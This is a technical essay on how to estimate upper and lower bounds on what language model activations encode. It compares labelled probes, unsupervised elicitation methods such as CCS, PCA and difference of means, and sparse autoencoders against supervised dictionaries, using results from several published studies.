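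Having more dimensions than examples can also cause errors, because a linear probe can then usually fit any training labels perfectly. Testing on new examples normally reveals this, unless they repeat words or sentence templates that the probe has memorised. Many dimensions also make a linear probe less simple than it sounds. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that if a network expands its input into enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can decode almost any smoothly varying property from them. Most of the variation in such activations may be unrelated to that property.

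### Counting the effort and removing the surface cue

Two later methods address these problems and still influence how researchers design probes. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Description length depends on how accurate the probe becomes and how hard it is to reach that accuracy.

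The easier of the two versions works in stages. Suppose a sender wants to transmit 1,000 true-or-false labels to a receiver. She sends the first 100 using 1 bit each. She and the receiver then train identical probes on those 100, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next 400. If the probe's cross-entropy on these is 0.5 bits per label, they take 200 bits. Both then retrain on all 500 labels, and if the cross-entropy falls to 0.2 bits per label, the last 500 take 100 bits. The total is 400 bits. If the labels followed no pattern, the probe would save nothing and the total would be at least about 1,000 bits.

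A nonlinear probe on ELMo's input layer, which contains word vectors without any context, was 96.3% accurate on random tags and 93.7% on real ones. Yet Voita and Titov's other version of description length, which includes the bits needed to send the probe itself, was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across the ten probe settings they tried on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was never shorter for them. Like cross-entropy, description length gives only a lower bound on the information present, because on average no code can use fewer bits per label than H(T | A). It is more useful for judging how regular the relation between activations and labels is.

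For surface cues, researchers often probe a baseline, such as the word vector alone, and subtract its score from the probe's score on the activation. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed how this can mislead. Imagine an activation that carries only the part-of-speech information that the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun in this sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so the baseline scores higher and the subtraction gives a negative number, even though the activation contains something the baseline lacks. Their solution gives the baseline B to both probes:

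I_V(A → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, A)

One probe gets B alone and the other gets B together with the activation. The difference between their results is the usable information that the activation adds. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, subtraction made part-of-speech information seem to decrease in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word decreased.

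In a study of truth, B could be the letters and words that Garg gave his text classifiers. The target quantity would then be the information about truth beyond what a simple reader gets from the wording. The lower estimate would have to leave out the wording in the same way.

### Why a score can be too low

A probe can miss a property completely if its family is too weak for the way the network stores it. In an interpretability puzzle from 2026, a small network read short texts and detected eight properties, such as whether a text mentioned food, a country or a person, with over 95% accuracy on each. At one hidden layer, linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For mentions of a country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487, about chance, while a small nonlinear probe had 0.987.

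The network stored two properties along one direction. Texts about food lay on the positive side of zero and other texts on the negative side. Texts that mentioned a country lay close to zero on either side, and the rest lay far from it. A linear probe can only set one threshold along a direction, so it cannot separate the middle from both ends. The squared position along this direction alone detected mentions of a country with an AUC of 0.976.

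A bracketing argument based on the linear probe would have put the upper estimate at chance, even though the network's later layers recovered the property almost every time. The puzzle used a tiny network, so it doesn't show how often language models store properties in this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) concludes more generally that when a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a form the probe can't recover well.

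The wrong layer can also make a score too low, as it did for negated sentences in Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes.

Too few labels also lower the score. Pimentel and colleagues blamed a shortage of training data for results like the one in Basque, where their probe did worse on BERT's activations than on fixed word vectors. Their probe for Marathi, with about 3,000 training words, left 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech. Their probe for Czech, with about 1.2 million words and a similar initial entropy, left 0.10 bits. The languages differ in other ways, so the amount of data may not explain all of the gap. A more direct check is to train the same probe on increasing amounts of data. If the score is still rising when the labels run out, it is probably too low.

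### The dispute over probe size

Pimentel and colleagues prefer the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because they aim to measure the information present in the representation. They reject the question of whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task, because the two are the same in terms of information.

This led Pimentel and colleagues to interpret some of Hewitt and Liang's evidence in the opposite way. The large nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and the linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the larger probe was combining separate cues in a way that might not reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that larger probes make fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who uses a smaller one will misjudge the model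 more often.

Supporters of simple probes instead want to know whether the model has already put the property into a form that is easy to read. The more a probe can compute for itself, the less its success shows about that. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from models that predict the properties of molecules and materials. The researchers removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition. They then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. As intended, a linear probe explained essentially none of the variance, but boosted decision trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained 68% to 95% of it.

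The study calls the trees' scores inflated. They do overstate what a linear reader can access, but they correctly measure the information present, because the regression had removed only the linear part. Much of the dispute is likewise about which quantity to measure. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may reveal how information is structured, but they object that "ease of extraction" has no good definition, except possibly usable information.

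*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) takes a position in between. It accepts nonlinear probes but proposes that a principled family of probes should be unaffected by an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as rotating, stretching or shifting the activations. The family of all linear probes and the family of all quadratic probes both meet this condition, and a quadratic probe would have solved the puzzle about countries.

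The larger probe is safer for an upper estimate of what the model itself uses, because the rest of the network is also nonlinear. However, its estimate may be far too high. If the definition of Q covers only linear probes, the larger probe is irrelevant.

### Whether the score survives new data

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, asked whether models represent how well a writer knows a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages, labelled with proficiency levels on the European scale from A1 to C2. They trained five kinds of probe, linear and nonlinear, on seven embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They scored how well the probes' predictions agreed with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, penalizing larger errors more.

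When the test essays came from the same corpora as the training essays, the probes averaged 0.587. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.446. When the test essays came from a corpus left out of training, the probes fell to 0.379 and the baseline to 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Scores fell for every kind of probe and every size of model.

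Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had relied on features of each corpus, such as its language and essay topics. But the corpora also assigned levels differently. Some averaged the marks of three raters, one used crowdsourced rankings, and another used the level of the course the student was taking. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would score lower on a corpus with a different standard. As estimates for proficiency in general, 0.587 is therefore probably too high and 0.379 may be too low.

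Stacey and colleagues, who trained over 2,000 probes, found a similar decline. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on data like its training data, 0.46 when trained on several other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability that the model gives to its own answer, a measure that needs no labels, scored 0.57 in every setting. If the probe trained on a single dataset supplied the upper estimate and the unlabelled measure supplied the lower one, the upper estimate would be below the lower.

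Linear probes could still do well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each kind of data separately, so the activations still contained the information. The relation between the activations and the correct answers had changed. A low score after transfer therefore shows that this probe doesn't generalise, but it doesn't limit what a probe trained on the new data could recover.

### Predicting activations from properties

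Scores for two properties are hard to compare, even when they come from the same layer. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the speech model wav2vec2. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, so these figures don't show that the speaker's identity influences the activations more than the speech sound does.

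Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to predict the activation from known properties such as the speaker, the speech sound and the acoustics. They measured the share of the activations' variance that the regression left unexplained, then removed one group of properties, refitted the regression and recorded how much that share grew. At every layer of the original wav2vec2, removing the speech sounds or the acoustics increased the unexplained share more than removing the speaker did.

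They also tested a version of the model that they had trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing the speaker left almost all the variance unexplained, while removing the speech sounds changed almost nothing. An ordinary probe could still decode the speech sounds from those layers, so a property can be decodable while accounting for very little of the activation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* reports a related pattern within one family of models, where the tested properties were easier to decode in the larger models but accounted for a smaller share of the variance.

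With the encoding probe, a group of properties can explain more variance just because it is described in more detail. A linear regression also misses nonlinear relations, and the method doesn't show what the model uses. Its result is a share of variance, so it can't serve as an upper estimate for a probe's accuracy. But it gives some indication of a property's salience, meaning how prominent the property is in the activations compared with other properties that vary in the same data. Methods without labels depend on salience much more than labelled probes do.

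### A checklist for an upper estimate

Before calling a probe's score an upper estimate, a researcher should be able to say yes to each of these:

- The probe and the unlabelled method use the same property, layer, token position and kind of sentence, all fixed in the definition of Q.
- The test examples are new, and they don't repeat the words or templates of the training examples unless Q is limited to those.
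- The researcher chose the layer, position and regularisation on validation data, after trying several of each.
- The score has stopped rising as the number of labels grows.
- Stronger readers, such as a quadratic probe and a small nonlinear one, don't do much better, or Q excludes them by definition.
- A control task built around the most likely shortcut gives a much lower score, and the activation adds information beyond a surface baseline.
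- Neither the unlabelled method nor the model's own answers do better than the probe on the same test.
- The write-up says "estimate" unless there is a proof that the score can't fall below Q.

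## Making the lower estimate without labels

Without labels, a researcher needs another reason to choose one direction in the activations over the others. SAEs are trained to find directions that help reconstruct the activations. Simpler methods take pairs of texts that differ in one respect and look for a pattern in how their activations differ. These methods use more human knowledge than "without labels" suggests.

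### Three ways to find a direction from contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two nearly identical texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true, and the researcher doesn't have to know which. She records the model's activation at the last token of each text.

The two activations differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each activation, then do the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference within a pair should have more to do with truth.

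Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p₋ the probability for the "No" text, the loss is the average over all pairs of

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes low confidence and gives such a probe a loss of 0.25. With the confidence term alone, a probe could reach zero loss by giving every text a probability of 0, but the consistency term raises that probe's loss to 1. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The answer to the question is yes if the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, here 0.85, is above 0.5.

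Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. It does not use consistency. Suppose the difference is roughly +v when "Yes" is correct and −v when "No" is correct, plus some unrelated variation. If each answer is correct half the time, the differences spread out along v in both directions, and PCA finds v as long as nothing unrelated varies more. In the tests where CCS averaged 71.2%, PCA reached 70.1%.

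The third method, difference of means, subtracts the average activation of texts without the property from the average of texts with it. This requires knowing which texts have the property, so the method is label-free only in the loose sense that it doesn't fit a classifier to the labels. A researcher who didn't know the answers couldn't use it on the normalised pairs above, because the "Yes" and "No" groups both average zero.

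Human knowledge enters each method at different points:

| | CCS | First principal component | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the pairs | Someone writes two opposite answers | Same as CCS | Someone also decides which text has the property |
| Fixing the sign | Test labels, in the published scores | Test labels, in the published scores | The labels of the two groups |
| Choosing the run | Lowest unlabelled loss of ten runs | One solution, so no choice | One solution, so no choice |

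Of these steps, choosing the run relies least on labels, because Burns and colleagues chose it by its loss, which doesn't depend on the answers. If they had kept the most accurate run instead, they would have needed labels for this step too. They did use the answers to balance each dataset so that each label was correct equally often, which a researcher with a truly unlabelled dataset can't do.

### When another feature is more prominent

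Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way CCS requires, and they had some evidence that what it finds isn't specific to one dataset. A probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other tasks. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, though, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was misleading.

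Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the consistency argument fails. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has the feature, and do the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the probe's answers depend only on that feature.

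A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p with 1 − p for both texts of a question flips the probe's answer but leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term is corrected to treat probabilities near 1 like those near 0. One can therefore turn any probe into another that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers, by flipping the answers that differ from that set.

The proofs don't show that a linear probe can compute such features, or that training would find them. In practice, the model, the prompt and the training procedure determine which feature CCS finds. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of both texts in each pair. PCA and k-means,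 which sorts the differences into two clusters, then separated the pairs by the added word. Many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, detected the added word perfectly. The accuracy of these methods on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%.

Readers were puzzled that a linear probe could do this. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give them equal probabilities and incur a heavy penalty for inconsistency. The probe instead has to detect a combination, giving a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". This works only if the model represents that combination along a separate direction, which some readers doubted models generally do. But the intended probe also has to detect a combination, because it depends on whether the word "positive" or "negative" matches the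 review. Subtracting the group averages removes neither combination, and it isn't clear what further normalisation would remove only one.

A more natural experiment added a character called Alice, who gave a random opinion of each review. The methods predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only be detecting whether the answer is the same word Alice used, not what she believes. In another version, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who avoids calling anything a company. Almost half of the CCS runs matched her wrong answers on texts about companies but were still fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed correct.

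Alice's opinions were random, so a method that tracked them scored 50% on sentiment. If she had been right 80% of the time, the same method would have scored about 80% even if the model didn't represent sentiment, and the lower estimate would have been too high.

Burns suggested that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so one could check each of them. Farquhar and colleagues replied that predicting internet text rewards a model for tracking what many groups believe, and that such beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. Some readers went further and argued that a model trained only to predict text has no knowledge of its own beyond its estimates of what writers think. If they are right, "what the model believes" does not refer to anything, so Q needs a different definition.

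### A floor, a ceiling and three kinds of harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on more realistic data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models, which had not been trained as assistants.

Their floor is a linear probe with random weights, and their ceiling is a linear probe trained on the true labels. Between these, they compared CCS and PCA with a probe trained on an easy labelled task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. To improve the results, they tried training a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, and combining the scores of many random probes or principal components. They also tested methods that only prompt the model, such as "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model labels some examples, is shown its own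 labels as worked examples, and labels the data again, over several rounds.

The random probe is a useful control, but it isn't a lower bound on anything in the model. If truth explains much of the difference within the pairs, even a random direction will pick up some of it. An unlabelled method that only matches the random probe therefore adds nothing to what the pairs supplied. Canavan and colleagues also used the correct answers in the comparison, because they chose whichever sign gave the unlabelled probes the higher AUC. They chose the layer by how well CCS did on ordinary maths problems.

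The first kind of harder data contained a prominent feature unrelated to truth. In one task, the models had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. When the prompt attributed one of the answers, chosen at random, to a professor, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 when the tense was changed. For political statements, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from every method except the ensembles of principal components matched whether the statement was left-wing more closely than whether it was correct. For comments from news sites, the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, but every unlabelled or easy-task method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as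 the explicitness labels, or better.

Canavan and colleagues attribute these results to salience, but they use what the methods found to infer which feature is more salient. An independent measure, such as the share of variance in the pair differences that each feature explains, would make the explanation easier to test.

The second kind of data was unbalanced. In the simple picture of PCA above, the variance along v is proportional to 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of questions to which "Yes" is the correct answer. This expression is 1 when s is 50% but only about 0.04 when s is 99%, so almost any other feature can vary more. When s is 0% or 100%, subtracting the group averages removes v entirely. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every maths solution in the training data was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which surprised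 the researchers and shows that the simple picture is incomplete. The model may be more certain that some solutions are wrong than that others are, and subtracting the averages would not remove that variation.

The results were poorer on a more practical task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those examples, exceeded an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data. In their summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers add that scores were already low on balanced data because of salient features such as answer length.

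The ceiling on this task may also be misleading, because a labelled probe could raise its score by detecting commands written by a weaker model. That model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

For the third kind of data, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middle scores to the opinions. To test this, they calculated the share of the total variance in scores that came from within the maths problems. This share is 50% if both kinds of text receive the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if the opinions all get the same middle score. Some methods ranked maths solutions with an AUC above 0.8, but none of the unlabelled or easy-task methods reached a share of 60%. CCS had largely learned to tell maths from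 politics, and bootstrapped prompting came to classify every liberal opinion as correct.

The two ideas for improvement helped in some cases but not reliably. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed a method to counter distracting features, which sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. When Canavan and colleagues applied it to the problems with a professor's answer, it made no appreciable difference. In real use, a researcher would have no labels to check against and so wouldn't see any of these failures.

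### Asking a model for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. For each example, the model sees all the other examples with their proposed labels and gives a probability to this example's label. The score of a whole set is

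score = α × (sum of the log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part alone would favour giving every example the same label. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as true. The search typically starts with eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and, especially early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck.

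In one test, the model received two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's. The method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels, while human annotators reached 60%. In another test, Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer poems that mentioned the sun and had the model choose the better of two poems. As they had expected, the method did no better than guessing, because the task contained no information about this preference.

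The poem test shows that an unlabelled score can be low even for a property that is easy to detect. The word "sun" is in the text, and a labelled probe could almost certainly find it. The method failed because nothing in the data or the question favoured sorting poems by that word.

This method uses human knowledge in the wording of the task and the rule about contradictions. The wording also specifies what "true" means, which should settle the sign that CCS leaves open. But the result is the accuracy of labels that the whole model produces with many examples in its context. It doesn't estimate what one layer represents, so pairing it with a labelled probe's score at that layer requires a further argument connecting the two.

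### Checking a figure of 97%

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) explicitly interprets an unlabelled score as a bound. He traces how the difference-of-means direction for a concept changes from layer to layer. To check these directions, he compared them with logistic regression, a standard way to train a labelled linear probe, on 17 concepts in six models with one to three billion parameters. He trained both methods on the same 400 texts at the same layer and tested them on 100 new texts.

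Across the 102 combinations, difference of means had an average AUC of 0.965 and logistic regression 0.998. Henry interprets this as a bound, with the unlabelled method recovering roughly 97% (0.965/0.998) of what the labelled one achieves when no labels are available. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the ratio is 0.465/0.498, or 93%.

Roughly three quarters of the total gap comes from the 22 combinations where difference of means scored below 0.95. Logistic regression added 0.119 on average in those, but only 0.002 in the 54 combinations where difference of means already reached 0.99.

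The shortfalls were mostly in four concepts: deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. For the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as its overall average, so the information was present and difference of means missed it. Deception was hard for both methods, with difference of means scoring 0.880 and logistic regression 0.976. Henry suspects that the deception labels are faulty. People who checked samples of the text pairs judged only about 63% of the deception pairs valid, because many of the texts that should have lacked deception expressed its opposite.

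A larger problem is that both methods used the labels. The dataset consists of pairs written by language models, kept only if several models agreed on the label. For the concept of exfiltration, about 72% of the pairs originally had their labels reversed, and Henry had to recompute the direction. If such errors are unrelated to the content of the pairs, they shrink the expected difference of means to 44% of its length and flip its sign. PCA on the pair differences would have given the same axis with or without these errors.

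The 97% figure therefore compares two ways of using labels and doesn't show what a method could do without them. Apart from sampling error, both averages are lower bounds on what the best linear readers could achieve, as are the two accuracies that Burns and colleagues reported. The average of 0.998 is the more informative bound.

Henry also compared difference of means with PCA on the same pairs, without first subtracting the group averages. If μ is the average difference within a pair, this kind of PCA finds the main direction of

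μμᵀ + (covariance of the differences)

When the average difference is large compared with the variation between pairs, the first term dominates and the two methods agree. At his preferred layers, difference of means had an AUC only 0.007 higher on average. But in 26 of the 204 combinations of concept, model and layer, the two directions clearly diverged (a cosine below 0.9), and PCA's AUC was lower by 0.139 on average. For PCA, then, a property is salient if it accounts for more of the variation in the pair differences than anything else does.

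### What a low score shows

A low score from a search without labels has at least three possible explanations. The model may not represent the property, it may represent the property less prominently than something else, or the search may have failed to find a direction that fits its own criterion well.

When an unlabelled method fails, a labelled probe helps to distinguish absence of the property from the other explanations. In one test by Farquhar and colleagues, the unlabelled methods did no better than chance at identifying the topic of a text from the activations of T5-11B, an older Google model. Logistic regression with labels solved the task, so they concluded that the information was there but perhaps not salient enough. They scored logistic regression on its own training examples, though, so overfitting could explain some of its success. Their conclusion is more plausible given the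 results of Burns and colleagues, whose labelled probes on the same model averaged 84.6% on held-out examples from ten datasets, including the one used in this test. If the labelled probe had failed too, the property might have been absent, or the probe might have been too weak.

To test for low salience, a researcher can identify which feature the method found instead and then hold it constant. Without the random words in the film reviews, the same methods recovered the sentiment well. Salience also depends on the task. When Farquhar and colleagues added the same words to the topic task on Chinchilla, the correct answer still lay along the first principal component and the added word along the second, so PCA remained accurate.

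A failed search can look the same as low salience. To check for this in CCS, one can take a successful probe trained with labels, adjust its scale and threshold to minimise the CCS loss, and compare that loss with the one CCS reached. If the probe's loss is lower, the CCS search stopped too early, and more random starts may help. If the probe's loss is higher, CCS found something that fits its criterion better than the property does. PCA always finds the direction of greatest variance in its sample, but with too few pairs that direction may be mostly noise.

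Even difference of means, which uses labels, can fail in this way. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, probes trained with labels decoded Henry's concepts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.999. But when he split the pairs in half and computed a direction from each half, the two directions had an average cosine of only 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. From a curve fitted to such comparisons, he estimates that Gemma-2-2b needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 to give equally stable directions. For a typical concept, reaching a cosine of 0.95 would take roughly 930 pairs instead of 63. Splitting the data is an easy check to run before treating a low score as a fact about the model.

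## Comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised dictionaries

Unlike contrast pairs, an SAE doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance. Researchers can judge what an SAE missed by comparing it with a supervised dictionary, a set of directions computed from labels.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes the strength of every latent from the activation a:

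f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either inactive or has a positive strength. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the latents' directions. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise the average over many activations of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

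The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

This objective doesn't refer to any particular property, so an SAE picks up a property only if doing so lowers the loss. Take a property that adds a vector of length m to the activation whenever it is present, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the property adds m² to the error. A latent with strength s changes that to (m − s)² + λs, which is lowest when s = m − λ/2. The latent then saves

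(m − λ/2)²

each time the property appears, and nothing if m is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a property of length 3 that appears in 1% of activations saves 0.0625 on average. An equally long property that appears in 0.01% of them saves a hundredth of that. When latents are scarce, strong and common properties therefore have an advantage, which is the SAE's version of salience.

Several newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each activation, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average across a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of several sizes together.

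### A supervised dictionary for completing names

Makelov, Lange and Nanda provide the clearest comparison of an SAE with a labelled reference in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024). They studied OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary", and the model's top prediction was correct about 91% of the time. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads involved in this task. Roughly, some heads detect which name is repeated and where it appears, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

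Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. Their dictionary has one direction for each value v of each attribute:

u_v = (average activation over sentences with value v) − (average activation over all sentences)

To reconstruct an activation, they add three of these directions, one per attribute, to the overall average. They computed the directions from 20,000 sentences and tested them on 5,000 others that used new names and a new template. Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently. For correlated attributes, they recommend least-squares regression, which separates their contributions.

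This dictionary misses the same attributes as a linear probe. With unlimited data, the directions for an attribute are all zero exactly when the best linear probe for it does no better than a constant guess. The dictionary would therefore miss a property stored like the mentions of a country in the 2026 puzzle, close to zero on either side.

Labels don't guarantee a good dictionary either. When Makelov and colleagues labelled the sentences by their first, second and third names instead, the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well. The attributes have to match what the model computes, and the researchers knew which ones to choose from earlier work on the attention heads.

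### Three tests of the two dictionaries

Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs only on sentences from the task, most of them with 1,024 latents, and others on general web text, with 8,192 latents. They then compared both kinds with the supervised dictionary in three tests.

The first test examines whether the reconstructions contain what the model needs. Its measure is the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the intact model. For sufficiency, the researchers replaced activations with their reconstructions and checked how much of this difference remained. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and left only the overall average plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing relevant, this should do as much damage as mean ablation, which leaves only the average. The necessity score is

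1 − |D_mean − D_removed| / |D_mean − D_intact|

where each D is the log-probability difference under that condition. If mean ablation lowered it from 3.3 to 1.3, and removing the reconstruction lowered it to 1.7, the score would be 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8.

The supervised dictionary did well on both parts with only three directions per activation. The task SAEs did clearly worse, although at most locations they recovered over 80% of the difference between mean ablation and the intact model, using fewer than 25 active latents. The web-text SAEs did worse still.

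In the second test, the researchers edited one attribute and left the others alone. With the supervised dictionary, they subtracted the direction for the old value and added the one for the new value. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the same next word as it did with the actual activations from a sentence with the new value. These edits succeeded more than 80% of the time.

For each sentence, an algorithm chose up to two, four or six SAE latents to remove or add, so as to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. The researchers didn't decide in advance which latents stood for which attribute. With the task SAEs, these edits could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be predicted. The web-text SAEs often needed 32 or more changes before the edits had a noticeable effect, and those edits sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction.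 Results for the repeated name were hard to interpret, because the unedited model often already gave the answer that the edit was meant to produce.

The third test measures how well individual latents match the attributes. Precision is the share of a latent's active sentences that have the property, and recall is the share of sentences with the property on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

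F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 0.8 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least two thirds. The supervised dictionary scores 1 by construction, so its score is not a useful comparison. Both kinds of SAE had many latents that matched an attribute or a combination of attributes, such as one of several names in a particular position. Keeping only the task SAE latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance.

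The supervised dictionary gives an upper estimate of how well a dictionary could do on this task, but not a bound. It gives each direction a fixed strength, whereas an SAE can vary the strength from one sentence to the next, so an SAE could do better. The SAE scores may also be lower than SAEs can achieve, because the researchers did not tune the training exhaustively.

### How an SAE can miss a property that is present

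In one attention head, the same activation carried both names, and ablating either one changed the log-probability difference by about 0.5. The task SAEs had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for almost all of the 216 names when the name was the one to be predicted, but for at most 22 when it was the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences, more than the number of possible combinations of the three attributes. They also tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, a wide range of penalties and up to 6,000 passes through the training data, but none of this solved the problem.

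A possible cause is that the supervised directions for the name to be predicted were slightly longer than those for the repeated name. As the researchers subtracted more of the longer directions from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. The researchers call this feature occlusion. The same effect appeared at an F1 threshold of 0.9 in a toy model where the two sets of directions differed only in length, but it faded at lower thresholds.

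The labelled reference showed that this head represents the repeated name, and the ablation showed that this information affects the output. Someone with only the SAE might have concluded that the head barely represents the name.

The other failure was that the SAEs split the order of the names, a yes-or-no attribute, over ten or more latents when one or two would be enough. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common meaning. SAEs trained from different random starts, or on different data, found similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. The training objective itself can reward splitting. In a toy example where the activations form just two clusters, an SAE with 1,000 suitably scaled random latents had a lower loss than the ideal SAE with two, even with unlimited data.

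Splitting makes a score based on one latent far too low. Suppose ten latents are each active on a different tenth of the sentences in which the repeated name comes second, and on no other sentences. If the two orders are equally common, the best single latent gives 55% accuracy and carries about 0.05 bits. A reader that checks whether any of the ten is active is always right and gets the full 1 bit.

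### Choosing the latent on one dataset and testing it on another

To score an SAE on a property, a researcher has to choose the relevant latents, usually with labels. In a large dictionary, this choice alone can produce a high score.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents that are unrelated to truth, each with a 50% chance of being active on any given sentence. A researcher tests them all on 100 sentences, half of them true. Each latent classifies 50 sentences correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that a particular latent gets 70 or more right is about 0.000039. The expected number of latents that do so is 16,384 × 0.000039 = 0.64, so the chance of finding at least one is nearly even. On average, the best latent scores about 70%. If its errors were split evenly between true and false sentences, it would appear to carry 0.12 bits of information about truth.

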